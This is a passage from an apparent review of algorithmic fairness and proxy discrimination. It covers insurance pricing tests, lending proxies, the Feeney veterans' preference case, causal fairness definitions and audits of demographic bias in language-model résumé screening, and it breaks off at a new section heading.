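Huang and Hooker applied both kinds of test to 34 car insurers in Illinois, using quotes that ProPublica journalists had collected for one imaginary driver in 923 postcodes. She was a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Her quotes averaged $482 in postcodes where most residents were not white, 35% more than the $356 average elsewhere, although insurers' losses per vehicle were only 12% higher. After controls for these losses and for whether the postcode was in Chicago, every insurer charged more in the minority postcodes, by $34 to $158 a year, compared with about $19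 for a 5% gap.

For the coefficient test, they corrected a statistical error. The usual formula treats the two regressions as independent, but both use the same prices, so their errors largely cancel in the comparison. The correct margin of error was 92% smaller on average, which made all 34 shifts statistically significant, when none had been under the usual formula. Sixteen also exceeded 10% of the original coefficient, the minimum Huang and Hooker had chosen for calling a feature a proxy.

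The feature they tested was the average loss in the area, and the shift in its coefficient adds little to the price comparison. By the standard formula for an omitted variable,

shift = price gap × δ

where the price gap is what remains after the controls, and δ measures how strongly an area's losses predict that it is a minority area. Since δ describes the postcodes, it is nearly the same for every insurer. With prices in logarithms, the published figures imply a δ of about 0.09 both for Metropolitan Property and Casualty, which had the largest gap, and for Garrison, which had the smallest. The 10% rule can then give odd verdicts, because it divides the shift by how strongly an insurer's prices depend on losses. It flags USAA Casualty, which charged $35 more in minority areas, but not Metropolitan Group, which charged $120 more.

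The price gaps themselves are harder to dismiss, but they do not prove discrimination, because real differences in cost could explain part of them. The loss figures combine all insurers and date from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017. The insurance industry objected that such averages are a poor guide to each company's own risks.

Huang and Hooker would also put the burden of proof on the insurer, which would have to show that its gap is within the limit. Under an ordinary significance test, an insurer with little data passes easily because its results are uncertain. Huang and Hooker would instead treat an uncertain result as a reason to collect more data. They test final prices because insurers also adjust prices to demand, which can undo the fairness of the underlying cost model.

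### Testing features without an outcome

Lenders often decide which features are too close to race or sex before they build a model, and some keep green, yellow and red lists. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a numerical test for making these decisions. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

Sharma objects to definitions like Prince and Schwarcz's, a version of which the Federal Reserve has used, because they depend on the outcome being predicted. The same feature could be a proxy in a model of loan defaults but not in a model of fraud, and a lender can't test for proxies until it has data on outcomes. Sharma instead measures a feature's "proxy capacity", which is how strongly its most revealing value indicates that someone belongs to a group.

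Suppose that a share π of applicants belongs to the group. The lender chooses a number B, and a feature fails if any of its values multiplies the odds of membership by B or more. This is the same as saying that the group's share among people with that value reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The threshold depends on π so that small groups get equal protection. If the lender used a fixed threshold of 95% for every group, a value would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19 to reach the threshold for a group that makes up half of applicants, and by 614 for one that makes up 3%.

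The support group clearly fails, because 90% of its members carry the gene and the threshold is 50% when B = 19 and 5% of applicants are carriers. It doesn't matter that most carriers never joined. A sports car multiplies the odds that its driver is male by 9, so it passes at B = 19 and fails at B = 3. The lender chooses B, and Sharma suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points.

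Measures of average association can miss features that strongly indicate group membership only at certain values. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of the records overall and 78% of those in one range of a feature, but the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02. In US census data, being born in the United States had higher mutual information, a common measure of association, with the category "Asian-Pacific Islander" than being born in China, India or Vietnam did.

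Sharma would adjust a failing feature instead of removing it. For example, a lender could cap the recorded length of credit histories so that very long ones no longer reveal an applicant's age. The general method adds a correction calculated from the applicant's other features. The lender uses data on group membership to train the correction but not to apply it. In a test that predicted income from Californian census data, having no high-school diploma indicated that a person was in the category "some other race". With one type of model, adjusting the education feature kept 51% to 89% of its contribution to accuracy, depending on the settings.

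The test is easy to reuse because it ignores the outcome, but for the same reason it doesn't measure harm. For example, a car that reveals the driver's sex doesn't distort the price if men and women cost the same to insure. The test also examines one feature at a time, so it can miss pairs of features that together reveal group membership, such as being single and wanting a car loan in the German data. And if a lender has estimated applicants' race from where they live, the test doesn't work for postcodes, the most disputed feature.

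### Thin credit files and redlined areas

In US lending, inference about race seems to be only part of the problem. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in 2021 that credit scores are noisier measures of default risk for groups that lenders have historically underserved, mainly because their credit files contain less information. Leaving protected attributes out of the model mattered much less. They estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would roughly halve the disparities in mortgage approvals. As with noisy test scores, thin files hurt creditworthy applicants most when the lender's standard is high.

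In 2022, Andreas Fuster and colleagues found that when mortgage lenders replace older statistical models with machine learning, Black and Hispanic borrowers are less likely to gain, and differences in interest rates grow. They attributed this mainly to the new models relating permitted features to default more flexibly, and less to the models' ability to infer which group a borrower belonged to. Removing proxies would therefore leave most of the increase in rate differences in place.

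Postcodes raise a different problem because past lending helped shape the neighbourhoods they describe. In the 1930s, a US federal agency called the Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew maps that graded neighbourhoods by lending risk and marked the lowest grade in red, which gave redlining its name. Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder compared areas on either side of the maps' boundaries and concluded in 2021 that the maps reduced home ownership and house values, and increased segregation, for decades. Some historians doubt that the maps had such large effects, because the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, was avoiding Black neighbourhoods before it could have used the maps.

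A postcode can predict repayment today partly because earlier residents could not borrow. The discrimination-free price doesn't correct for this. In the bank example, the repayment rate within each area is the same for every race, so averaging over race doesn't change the predictions, and the bank still rejects 60% of Black applicants.

### The law in Europe and the United States

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women equal premiums, but let member states exempt insurers that had statistics showing that sex affected risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The court ruled that an exemption with no end date defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment.

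The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow features that correlate with sex if they are real risk factors in their own right. For example, insurers may charge more for a powerful engine even if more men have one. The guidelines would permit a surcharge for the sports car in the second row of the table, but they don't settle whether the surcharge may be 40 when the car adds only 30 to the cost. Montserrat Guillén suggested in 2012 that insurers could use features highly correlated with sex as proxies for it. Lindholm and colleagues think this may be indirect discrimination. They add that indirect discrimination also involves a systematic disadvantage for the protected group, so the law may not require their adjustment wherever such inference occurs.

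In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and regulators long applied it to disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Act. The proposal did not cover the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under that law in 2015. Sharma (2026) still describes US lenders as generally subject to liability for both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

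If disparate impact matters less, the definition of a proxy matters more, because a lender that uses a proxy may face a claim of disparate treatment. Regulators have not given lenders a measure or threshold for identifying proxies. Sharma also notes that the law has not settled whether lenders may use data on race or sex to adjust their models during development. The discrimination-free price depends on such data, but US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race outside mortgage lending.

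## Veterans' preference in public jobs

Massachusetts used to fill most of its civil service jobs from ranked lists that put military veterans ahead of almost everyone else. The rule did not mention sex, but nearly all veterans were men. Lenders and insurers use postcodes and car types to make predictions, whereas the state preferred veterans mainly to reward their service. A more accurate model would therefore not settle whether the rule was fair.

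Helen Feeney, whose lawsuit led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), had worked for the state since 1963 and was not a veteran. In 1971 she scored second-highest on an exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The veterans' preference placed her sixth, behind five male veterans, and a veteran with a lower score got the job. In 1973 she scored third-highest for another post but ranked behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower. She sued in 1975, arguing that the preference denied women the equal protection of the laws.

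About 47% of men over 18 in Massachusetts were veterans, compared with 0.8% of women. Learning that someone was a veteran therefore multiplied the odds that the person was a man by about 59. Federal policy had produced this gap. From 1948 to 1967, it limited women to 2% of enlisted personnel, and they faced stricter entry requirements than men. The draft also applied only to men, which the Court thought explained most of the gap.

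The preference did women little harm at first. When the state adopted it in 1896, it covered only Civil War veterans, who were all men and mostly past middle age. Nine of the 647 people the state appointed that year were veterans. The harm grew as legislators extended the preference to veterans of later wars.

The Court upheld the preference by seven votes to two. Under the Constitution, a neutral law that burdens one group is invalid only if lawmakers had a discriminatory purpose. The majority held that they must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to that group, and not merely "in spite of" it. Massachusetts legislators must have known that most veterans were men, but the majority saw no evidence that they wanted to keep women out. Justice Stevens added that the rule disadvantaged 1,867,000 males as well as 2,954,000 females, which made it an unlikely way to favour men. (His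 figures seem to include children. Otherwise, given the shares of veterans, they would imply 6.5 million adults in a state of fewer than 6 million people.)

Justice Marshall replied in dissent that lawmakers can want both to help one group and to hold back another. Until 1971 the preference had not applied to jobs "especially calling for women". To him, this showed that legislators understood the preference's effect on women and had exempted only low-paid clerical work. He also pointed to milder alternatives, such as the five or ten points that most states added to a veteran's examination score. The majority thought this irrelevant, because a smaller preference would be no more neutral than a larger one.

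Feeney did not bring a disparate impact claim like the one in *Griggs*. The Civil Rights Act has a clause protecting veterans' preferences, and both sides assumed that it ruled out such a claim.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

A study that compared men and women with the same examination score and service record would have found no discrimination in the Massachusetts lists. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) gives definitions that cover what this comparison misses. Direct discrimination means treating people with the same record differently because of their group. Total discrimination is the difference in average treatment between groups of people who started out equally qualified. Systemic discrimination is the part of that difference that arises because direct discrimination in earlier or related decisions left the groups with different records.

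Let r_m(s) and r_w(s) be the chances that an employer interviews a man or a woman with record s. Let P_m(s) and P_w(s) be the shares of equally qualified men and women who have that record. Then

total = Σₛ r_m(s) · [P_m(s) − P_w(s)] + Σₛ [r_m(s) − r_w(s)] · P_w(s)

The first sum is systemic discrimination and the second is direct. Suppose that earlier employers gave a first job to 60% of men and 20% of equally able women. The present employer interviews half of all experienced applicants, 20% of inexperienced men and 10% of inexperienced women. It therefore interviews 38% of men and 18% of women. If it treated women as it treats men, it would interview 26% of them, so 12 of the 20 points are systemic and eight are direct. (Applying the women's rule to both sexes would instead give 16 and four. The definitions allow either.)

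Bohren and colleagues estimated the split in practice by sending invented job applications to automotive firms in the United States. Among applicants without experience, the callback rate was 13 percentage points higher for those with distinctively white names than for those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with experience, the gap was 4 points. Experience raised the callback rate by 10 points. They counted local vacancies and asked hiring managers how often a callback leads to a job, to work out how the first gap would lead to unequal experience. They concluded that about half of total discrimination in the second round of hiring was systemic. That share is less certain than the callback gaps because it depends on the managers' answers and on how many jobs people apply for.

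Telling employers about earlier discrimination may not help much. In an earlier version of the work, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) asked hiring managers to rate résumés whose work experience reflected the discrimination found in a previous study. Although the managers knew how the differences in experience had arisen, they rated the résumés with Black names and less experience about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Almost all of this gap came from the difference in experience.

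The Massachusetts lists involved no direct discrimination by the state. If applicants had resembled the adult population, and veterans had a 50% chance of a job and everyone else 10%, then 29% of men and 10% of women would have got jobs, and the whole gap would be systemic. This assumes that the analysis starts before anyone joined the armed forces. If it starts with people who already have the same service record, total discrimination is zero. Bohren and colleagues leave the starting point to the researcher.

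### Paths from sex to the job

Causal definitions of fairness also require a choice about military service. They start from a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. For the Massachusetts lists, the diagram is

sex → military service → place on the list ← examination score

No arrow runs directly from sex to the list. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines two kinds of discrimination in such diagrams. One is unresolved discrimination, which a decision shows if some path leads to it from the protected attribute without passing through a "resolving variable", meaning a variable that the protected attribute affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. The paper's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate overall because they applied to more competitive departments.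 If choice of department is a resolving variable, the path from sex to admission through department is acceptable.

Proxy discrimination works the other way round. Every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable that we have labelled a proxy. Let V be 1 for veterans and 0 for others, and let R be the score that decides a candidate's place on the list. If service is a proxy, the list avoids proxy discrimination only if

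P(R | do(V = 1)) = P(R | do(V = 0))

where "do" means setting a person's veteran status directly, whatever would normally have caused it. The preference clearly violates this condition. Whether that matters depends on the label.

| Label for military service | Unresolved discrimination | Proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving variable | No | No |
| Proxy for sex | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | No |

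The diagram and the data are the same in all three rows, and none of the judges disagreed about the arrows. The majority in effect chose the first row. It called the aims of the preference legitimate and said that discrimination against women in the military was "not on trial in this case". Marshall rejected that choice because the preference carried over the results of military policies that had nothing to do with women's fitness for civilian work. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts had also rejected it in *Feeney v. Com. of Mass* (1978), holding that decades of restrictive enlistment rules kept the preference from being neutral. It ruled for Feeney, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

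In other cases, people may also disagree about the arrows in the causal diagram, and data alone may not show who is right. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two diagrams that produce identical records, so no statistical test can distinguish them. In the first, the protected attribute affects the best prediction only through a resolving variable. In the second, the prediction combines the attribute with another feature, and the result equals the resolving variable for every person. Only the second diagram shows unresolved discrimination.

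Labelling service a proxy would also require more than abolishing the preference. Massachusetts gave credit for training and experience in its examination grades, so service could have raised a veteran's grade X. If it added five points on average, a list ranked by X alone would still depend on service. The method that Kilbertus and colleagues propose would rank people by

R = X − 5V

The state would have to take five points off every veteran's grade, even if those points reflected useful skills. It would also need to know how much service itself affects grades. Simply comparing veterans with non-veterans could mislead, because most veterans are men and sex may affect grades in other ways.

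### If Feeney had been a man

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different group. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and protected attribute a,

P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. U stands for background facts about the person that the attribute does not affect. To apply the definition, an analyst infers U from the person's record, changes the attribute, and then recalculates everything the attribute affects.

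In one example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but do not drive more aggressively, so an insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges that group. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that also knows race can separate the two reasons for choosing red and charge only for aggressive driving. This makes its price counterfactually fair, unlike the price set without knowing race.

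The veterans' preference fails this test. Based on the adult averages, Feeney would have had a 47% chance of being a veteran if she had been a man, and a veteran with her 1971 score would probably have ranked first or second instead of sixth. But the test makes no exception for resolving variables, so the Berkeley admissions can also fail it even when no department treats men and women differently. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues that counterfactual fairness is not necessary for fairness, because a decision can be fair even when the protected attribute affects it indirectly.

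In path-specific fairness, which Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser developed in 2017, the analyst changes the attribute only along the paths considered unfair. For the preference, one might ask whether a woman would have served if the military had applied the same entry rules to her as to men and her wish to serve had stayed the same. A woman turned away because of the quota would have a complaint, but one who never wanted to enlist would not.

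The draft makes this difficult. Many male veterans did not want to enlist either, so a man equally uninterested in serving might have been drafted anyway and received the preference. It is a moral question whether the path through the draft is unfair to women, who avoided compulsory service but lost the reward for it. Kilbertus and colleagues call judging every path "tedious in practice", but the harder problem here is that people would judge the paths differently.

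### The objection that sex and race cannot be switched

Critics object that nobody can change a person's sex or race while keeping everything else the same. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an analyst must choose which imagined worlds to compare and decide how close each is to the real one. That choice can determine the result. A male Feeney who had also stayed out of the military would have ranked sixth, just as she did, but one who had lived as other men of his generation did might well have served.

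The philosopher Lily Hu, whose work Hellman discusses, argues that some of the social facts that correlate with being Black are part of what being Black is. If she is right, it makes no sense to talk of changing someone's race while holding those facts fixed.

Kilbertus and colleagues reply that analysts can intervene on something more concrete, such as the name on a résumé. In Feeney's case, a legislature can change how much military service counts, even though nobody can change her sex. Bohren and colleagues similarly vary the names on applications, and then the work experience that earlier discrimination would have produced. Such experiments avoid the objection, but they measure the effects of particular signals and credentials and cannot show what someone's whole life would have been like in another group.

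*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) keeps the protected attribute fixed and varies the starting circumstances instead. In Feeney's case, this would mean comparing what she, as a woman, would have needed to reach the top of the list with what a man would have needed. She would have needed one of the few military places open to women, whereas a man might have needed only a draft notice. This avoids imagining her as a man, but someone still has to decide which starting circumstances are comparable.

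*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) offers a more modest defence of causal models, arguing that they expose assumptions people would otherwise leave unstated. That seems right for the Massachusetts case. The diagram makes clear that the judges disagreed about whether service justifies the preference, not about the facts, although it cannot resolve that disagreement.

### What makes service a proxy for sex

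Tschantz breaks proxy discrimination into seven elements and suggests that the more of them a case has, the better the term fits. The veterans' preference has five of the seven.

| Element | In the Massachusetts case | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Service indicates sex | Yes |
| Use | Service affects who gets the job | Yes |
| Target unused | The state does not use sex itself | Yes |
| Impact | Fewer women get the best jobs | Yes |
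| Consequence | Using service causes that impact | Yes |
| Use because of capacity | The state uses service because it indicates sex | Not shown |
| Substitution | The state uses service because it cannot use sex | Not shown |

The two missing elements concern why the state used military service as a criterion, which is what the Supreme Court cared about. On the Court's account, a neutral feature is a proxy only if someone chose it because it correlates with the protected attribute. This protects lawmakers who had another purpose, but it works poorly for machine learning. As Hellman notes, hardly any model would use a proxy on this account, because an algorithm has no intentions of its own. Tschantz also allows a causal reading, in which a learning algorithm may give weight to sports cars because their drivers tend to be men, even though nobody intended this.

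The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson instead defines a proxy by its history. A feature is a proxy if discrimination against a group explains why the feature picks out the people it does, whether or not it currently correlates with membership in the group. Her account explains why a postcode can be a proxy for race in a formerly redlined city, and it clearly covers women whom the enlistment quota turned away. The draft is a less clear case, because it forced men to serve but did not bar women from volunteering. If the draft produced most of the gap, veteran status is clearly a proxy on Johnson's account only if exempting women also counts as discrimination against them. The account also fails to count membership in the Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease as a proxy, because members would join even if nobody had ever discriminated against them.

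Hellman argues that examples like these cannot show which account is correct, because people use "proxy" in all of these ways. She proposes to define the concept by its purpose: in discrimination law, calling a feature a proxy should mean that we ought to treat its use like the use of the protected attribute itself. Using the feature would then need the same strong justification, though it could still be permissible. Deciding which features count as proxies depends on two disputed questions: whether discrimination depends on a person's reasons or on what causes the decision, and why the law protects some attributes and not others.

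Hellman argues that causes matter, and that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. On her account, a feature is therefore a proxy if the protected attribute helps cause the feature's effect on the decision and using the feature conveys a similarly demeaning message. She thinks marking down graduates of Wellesley meets this test because people know it is a women's college. Postcodes in lending are a less clear case, since many people associate them with redlining. She does not apply the test to veterans' preference, but the preference probably wouldn't count as a proxy, because most people would understand it as gratitude to soldiers rather than contempt for women.

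This approach explains why the label matters, but it depends on a feature's public meaning. Many features in machine learning models, such as a combination of browsing habits, have no public meaning. A model could use such a combination to exclude women almost as effectively as a rule against hiring them, but Hellman's test might not count it as a proxy.

### When a neutral rule is direct discrimination

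British law gives intent a smaller role. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords considered a council that gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners, not to favour women. The Lords held, by three votes to two, that this was direct sex discrimination, because James would have swum free but for his sex.

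Both rules relied on a status that the state had given to men and women on different terms. But at 61, every woman had reached pension age and no man had, whereas some women were veterans and many men were not. In later cases, British courts have treated a neutral criterion as direct discrimination only when it corresponded exactly to a protected characteristic. A British court would therefore probably treat a veterans' preference as indirect discrimination. It would then ask whether the preference was a proportionate way to help veterans, taking into account the five-point and ten-point alternatives.

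Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in 2023 that some algorithms discriminate directly under EU law, although most scholars had treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1990 that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. It did not matter that most women are not pregnant at any given time. By the same reasoning, a model that marks down graduates of women's colleges could be direct discrimination. The developer could not then defend the model by showing that it predicts well, because EU law allows direct discrimination only under specific exceptions. The argument is strongest for features found in only one group, and most proxies are also found in others.

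### US policy on impact and intent

The United States has moved further towards focusing on intentional discrimination. After President Trump's order on disparate impact, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, told its staff in September 2025 to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against practices with discriminatory effects in programmes that receive federal money. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still bring such claims themselves, as in the lawsuit against Workday, which makes hiring software.

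The government has also challenged neutral criteria meant to help minorities. In July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance for universities and other recipients of federal funds. According to the passage Hellman quotes, criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting are unlawful if they "function as proxies" for protected characteristics and the institution intends to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A college that prefers applicants whose parents did not attend university could therefore break the law if its aim is to admit more Black students, but might not if its only aim is to help poorer families.

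In *Feeney*, the Court held that a neutral rule is not sex discrimination without a discriminatory purpose, but it did not decide whether choosing a neutral rule to increase diversity makes it discrimination. Legal scholars disagree about that. Hellman and Sonja Starr have argued that colleges may use neutral means to increase racial diversity, and Brian Fitzpatrick has argued that they may not.

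The guidance also creates a legal risk for developers who try to make their models fairer. A test based on intent poses little risk to a developer who keeps a feature despite its harm to a minority. But a developer who replaces the feature to reduce that harm leaves a record of having considered race, which an opponent could present as evidence of discriminatory purpose.

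## Résumé screening by software and language models

Many employers use software to sort job applications before a person reads them. Some programs learn from an employer's past decisions, and others use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to score each résumé. Deleting an applicant's name, race and sex doesn't stop either kind from inferring race and sex from other details. A degree from Morehouse suggests a Black man, and one from Wellesley suggests a woman. A graduation date indicates a person's approximate age, and a gap between jobs may reflect an illness or the birth of a child.

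Several weak clues can also combine to indicate an applicant's sex. Suppose that half of applicants are women, and that five words are each 1.5 times as common on women's résumés as on men's. If the words occur independently within each sex, a résumé with all five is 1.5⁵, or 7.6, times as likely to be a woman's as a man's, which is an 88% chance that a woman wrote it.

### What remains after the name is gone

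Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how well a model can still guess an applicant's sex after such deletions. They started with 709,000 résumés from eight US technology firms and matched men and women with similar education, experience and skills, so that a model couldn't rely on differences in the jobs they do. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that nothing on the résumé revealed the applicant's sex.

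| Removed from the résumé | Type of model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names and contact details | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same as in the previous row | Neural network that uses context | 0.82 |

Words that suggested an applicant was a woman included "ballet" and "volunteered", while "forklift" and "intramural" suggested a man. Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted thousands more of the words that most revealed gender. They could lower the AUC to about 0.7 before a second model became worse at predicting which applicants the firms had called back. But they didn't retrain the network after each deletion, so a new one might have inferred gender from words that the old one hadn't used.

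Software can also add clues about an applicant's gender. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues asked five language models to write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, each paired with the same 40 names, half men's and half women's. After the researchers removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, a simple classifier could still reliably tell which résumés the models had written for men. It relied on subtle differences in how the models chose between equivalent, gender-neutral words. Whether a name was Turkish or German left a much weaker trace. As more applicants use language models to write their résumés, removing names may therefore hide less than employers expect.

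The mixture formula implies that being able to infer an applicant's sex distorts a prediction only if the label also differs between equally qualified men and women. Amazon's recruiting tool met both conditions. It learned from past hiring, which had favoured men, and it rated men's résumés higher without having the applicants' sex as an input. Parasurama and Sedoc note that men more often used words such as "executed" and "captured". Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had also marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", and that Amazon had abandoned it. If the tool had been made to ignore those terms, it could still have learned from many others.

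### Credentials that help some applicants more than others

A credential can also work differently for different groups, in either of two ways. Let X = 1 if an applicant has the credential, let Y be later performance in the job, and let Ŷ = 1 if the employer calls the applicant back. The credential predicts differently if this quantity varies between groups:

E[Y | X = 1, A = a] − E[Y | X = 0, A = a]

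Employers read it differently if this one does:

P(Ŷ = 1 | X = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | X = 0, A = a)

An internship might improve performance equally in two groups while employers give only one group credit for it. A group-aware model trained on those employers' callbacks would then learn a difference in slope that comes from how recruiters treat the internship, not from how it affects applicants' performance.

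For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues measured how employers read credentials. In 2016 and 2017 they sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements, assigning names and credentials at random. Employers called back about 15% of applicants. Black men's callback rate was 2.1 percentage points lower than White men's, and Black women's was 1.4 points lower. The gap for Black men was 5.1 points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative support.

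Braun and colleagues attribute this pattern to discretion, meaning how far an employer must rely on judgment instead of facts it can check. They estimated discretion for each occupation from ratings of its tasks:

discretion = judgment / (judgment + routine)

Here a job's "judgment" rises with the amount of analytical and interpersonal work it involves, and its "routine" with the amount of repetitive, rule-based work. The study divided the jobs at the median and compared White men with all other applicants as one group (White women, and Black and Hispanic applicants of both sexes).

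In low-discretion jobs, where the gap was only about two points, an internship in sales or client work narrowed it by 4.1 points, and programming and data analysis skills narrowed it by 3.7. These estimates imply that the credentials more than closed the gap, although the reversal could be due to chance. In high-discretion jobs, neither credential helped the other applicants more than it helped White men. Study abroad raised callbacks overall but didn't narrow the gap even in low-discretion jobs, perhaps because it indicates family money more than skill.

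The random assignment makes the low-discretion result fairly convincing. The contrast between the two kinds of job is weaker evidence, because researchers cannot assign discretion at random, and high-discretion jobs also differ in other ways, such as pay. After a correction for testing six credentials, the contrast remained clear only for the sales internship.

Their explanation resembles the one for noisy test scores. They assume that employers judge some groups less accurately, and that a verifiable credential makes up for this where employers give it weight. The explanation also depends on employers relying on their own judgment even when it is unreliable. If employers properly discounted their own judgment of the groups they judge less accurately, the result could be a smaller gap in high-discretion jobs, or even the opposite pattern.

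The experiment can't show whether the internship predicts performance differently between groups, because the applicants are invented and have no job performance to measure. An employer could look for such a difference among the people it hired, but it would have no performance data for the applicants it rejected, just as colleges have grades only for the students who enrolled.

### Language models as screeners

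Researchers have adapted this kind of experiment to language models. Many early studies changed only the applicant's name, while others used different cues, such as dialect. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. More recent audits have produced conflicting results about which groups the models favour.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applicants who differed only in their names, and asked whether to advance each one to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs that compared a White name with a Black one. It advanced only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all these pairs. The table shows the gaps for some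 of the models.

| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 points | −2.1 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 points | −0.2 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 newer models clearly favoured White names, and none of those tested for gender clearly favoured men's names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past equal treatment and then back towards it. They didn't test that explanation, and the study includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so its comparison of older and newer models relies on a single older model.

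In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries from 2,484 anonymous résumés, each turned into 12 versions to cover two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. Every model gave the men's versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences by race were less consistent.

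Part of that gap comes from the descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues separated the effect of the descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. They used 300 résumés and four of the models, each in the role of a regular recruiter and then a senior expert. Masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four cases, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

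The two audits needn't contradict each other. DeepSeek models appear in both, and a model could advance more women to interviews while suggesting lower pay for them. An employer that tested only interview selection would miss the lower pay suggestions. The salary study also included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are old by late-2026 standards.

Leaving out names can change the result again. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and suggested ethnicity and sex only through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Across 18 models, résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men did best. Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

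The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from these markers, mainly from languages. When Tan and colleagues removed the languages along with the other markers, one model's F1 score for ethnicity (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.97 to 0.13. This suggests that a model can treat names evenly and still favour a group through other cues. But the groups and the country differ from those in the American name studies. Tan and colleagues also deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less.

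A model's bias can also depend on the details of the task. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details. The resulting gaps favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. In a 2025 study by An and colleagues, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of an audit can affect its result about as much as demographic bias does. An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit of the same model, and would need to test the model with its own prompt and jobs.

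Audits that hold qualifications fixed also can't show how a model would treat real groups of applicants, whose qualifications differ. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,800 résumés that match US population statistics for five occupations. They divide the effect that race or sex has on a score through the contents of a résumé into two parts:

indirect effect = effect through education and experience + effect through name and address

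If one group's qualifications raise its average score by three points and its names and addresses lower it by three, comparing averages won't reveal either effect. Yu and colleagues treat the effect of qualifications as legally defensible and the effect of names and addresses as not. But Bohren and colleagues' experiments showed that work experience can itself result from earlier discrimination, so the effect of qualifications can also reflect discrimination.

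### Difference awareness

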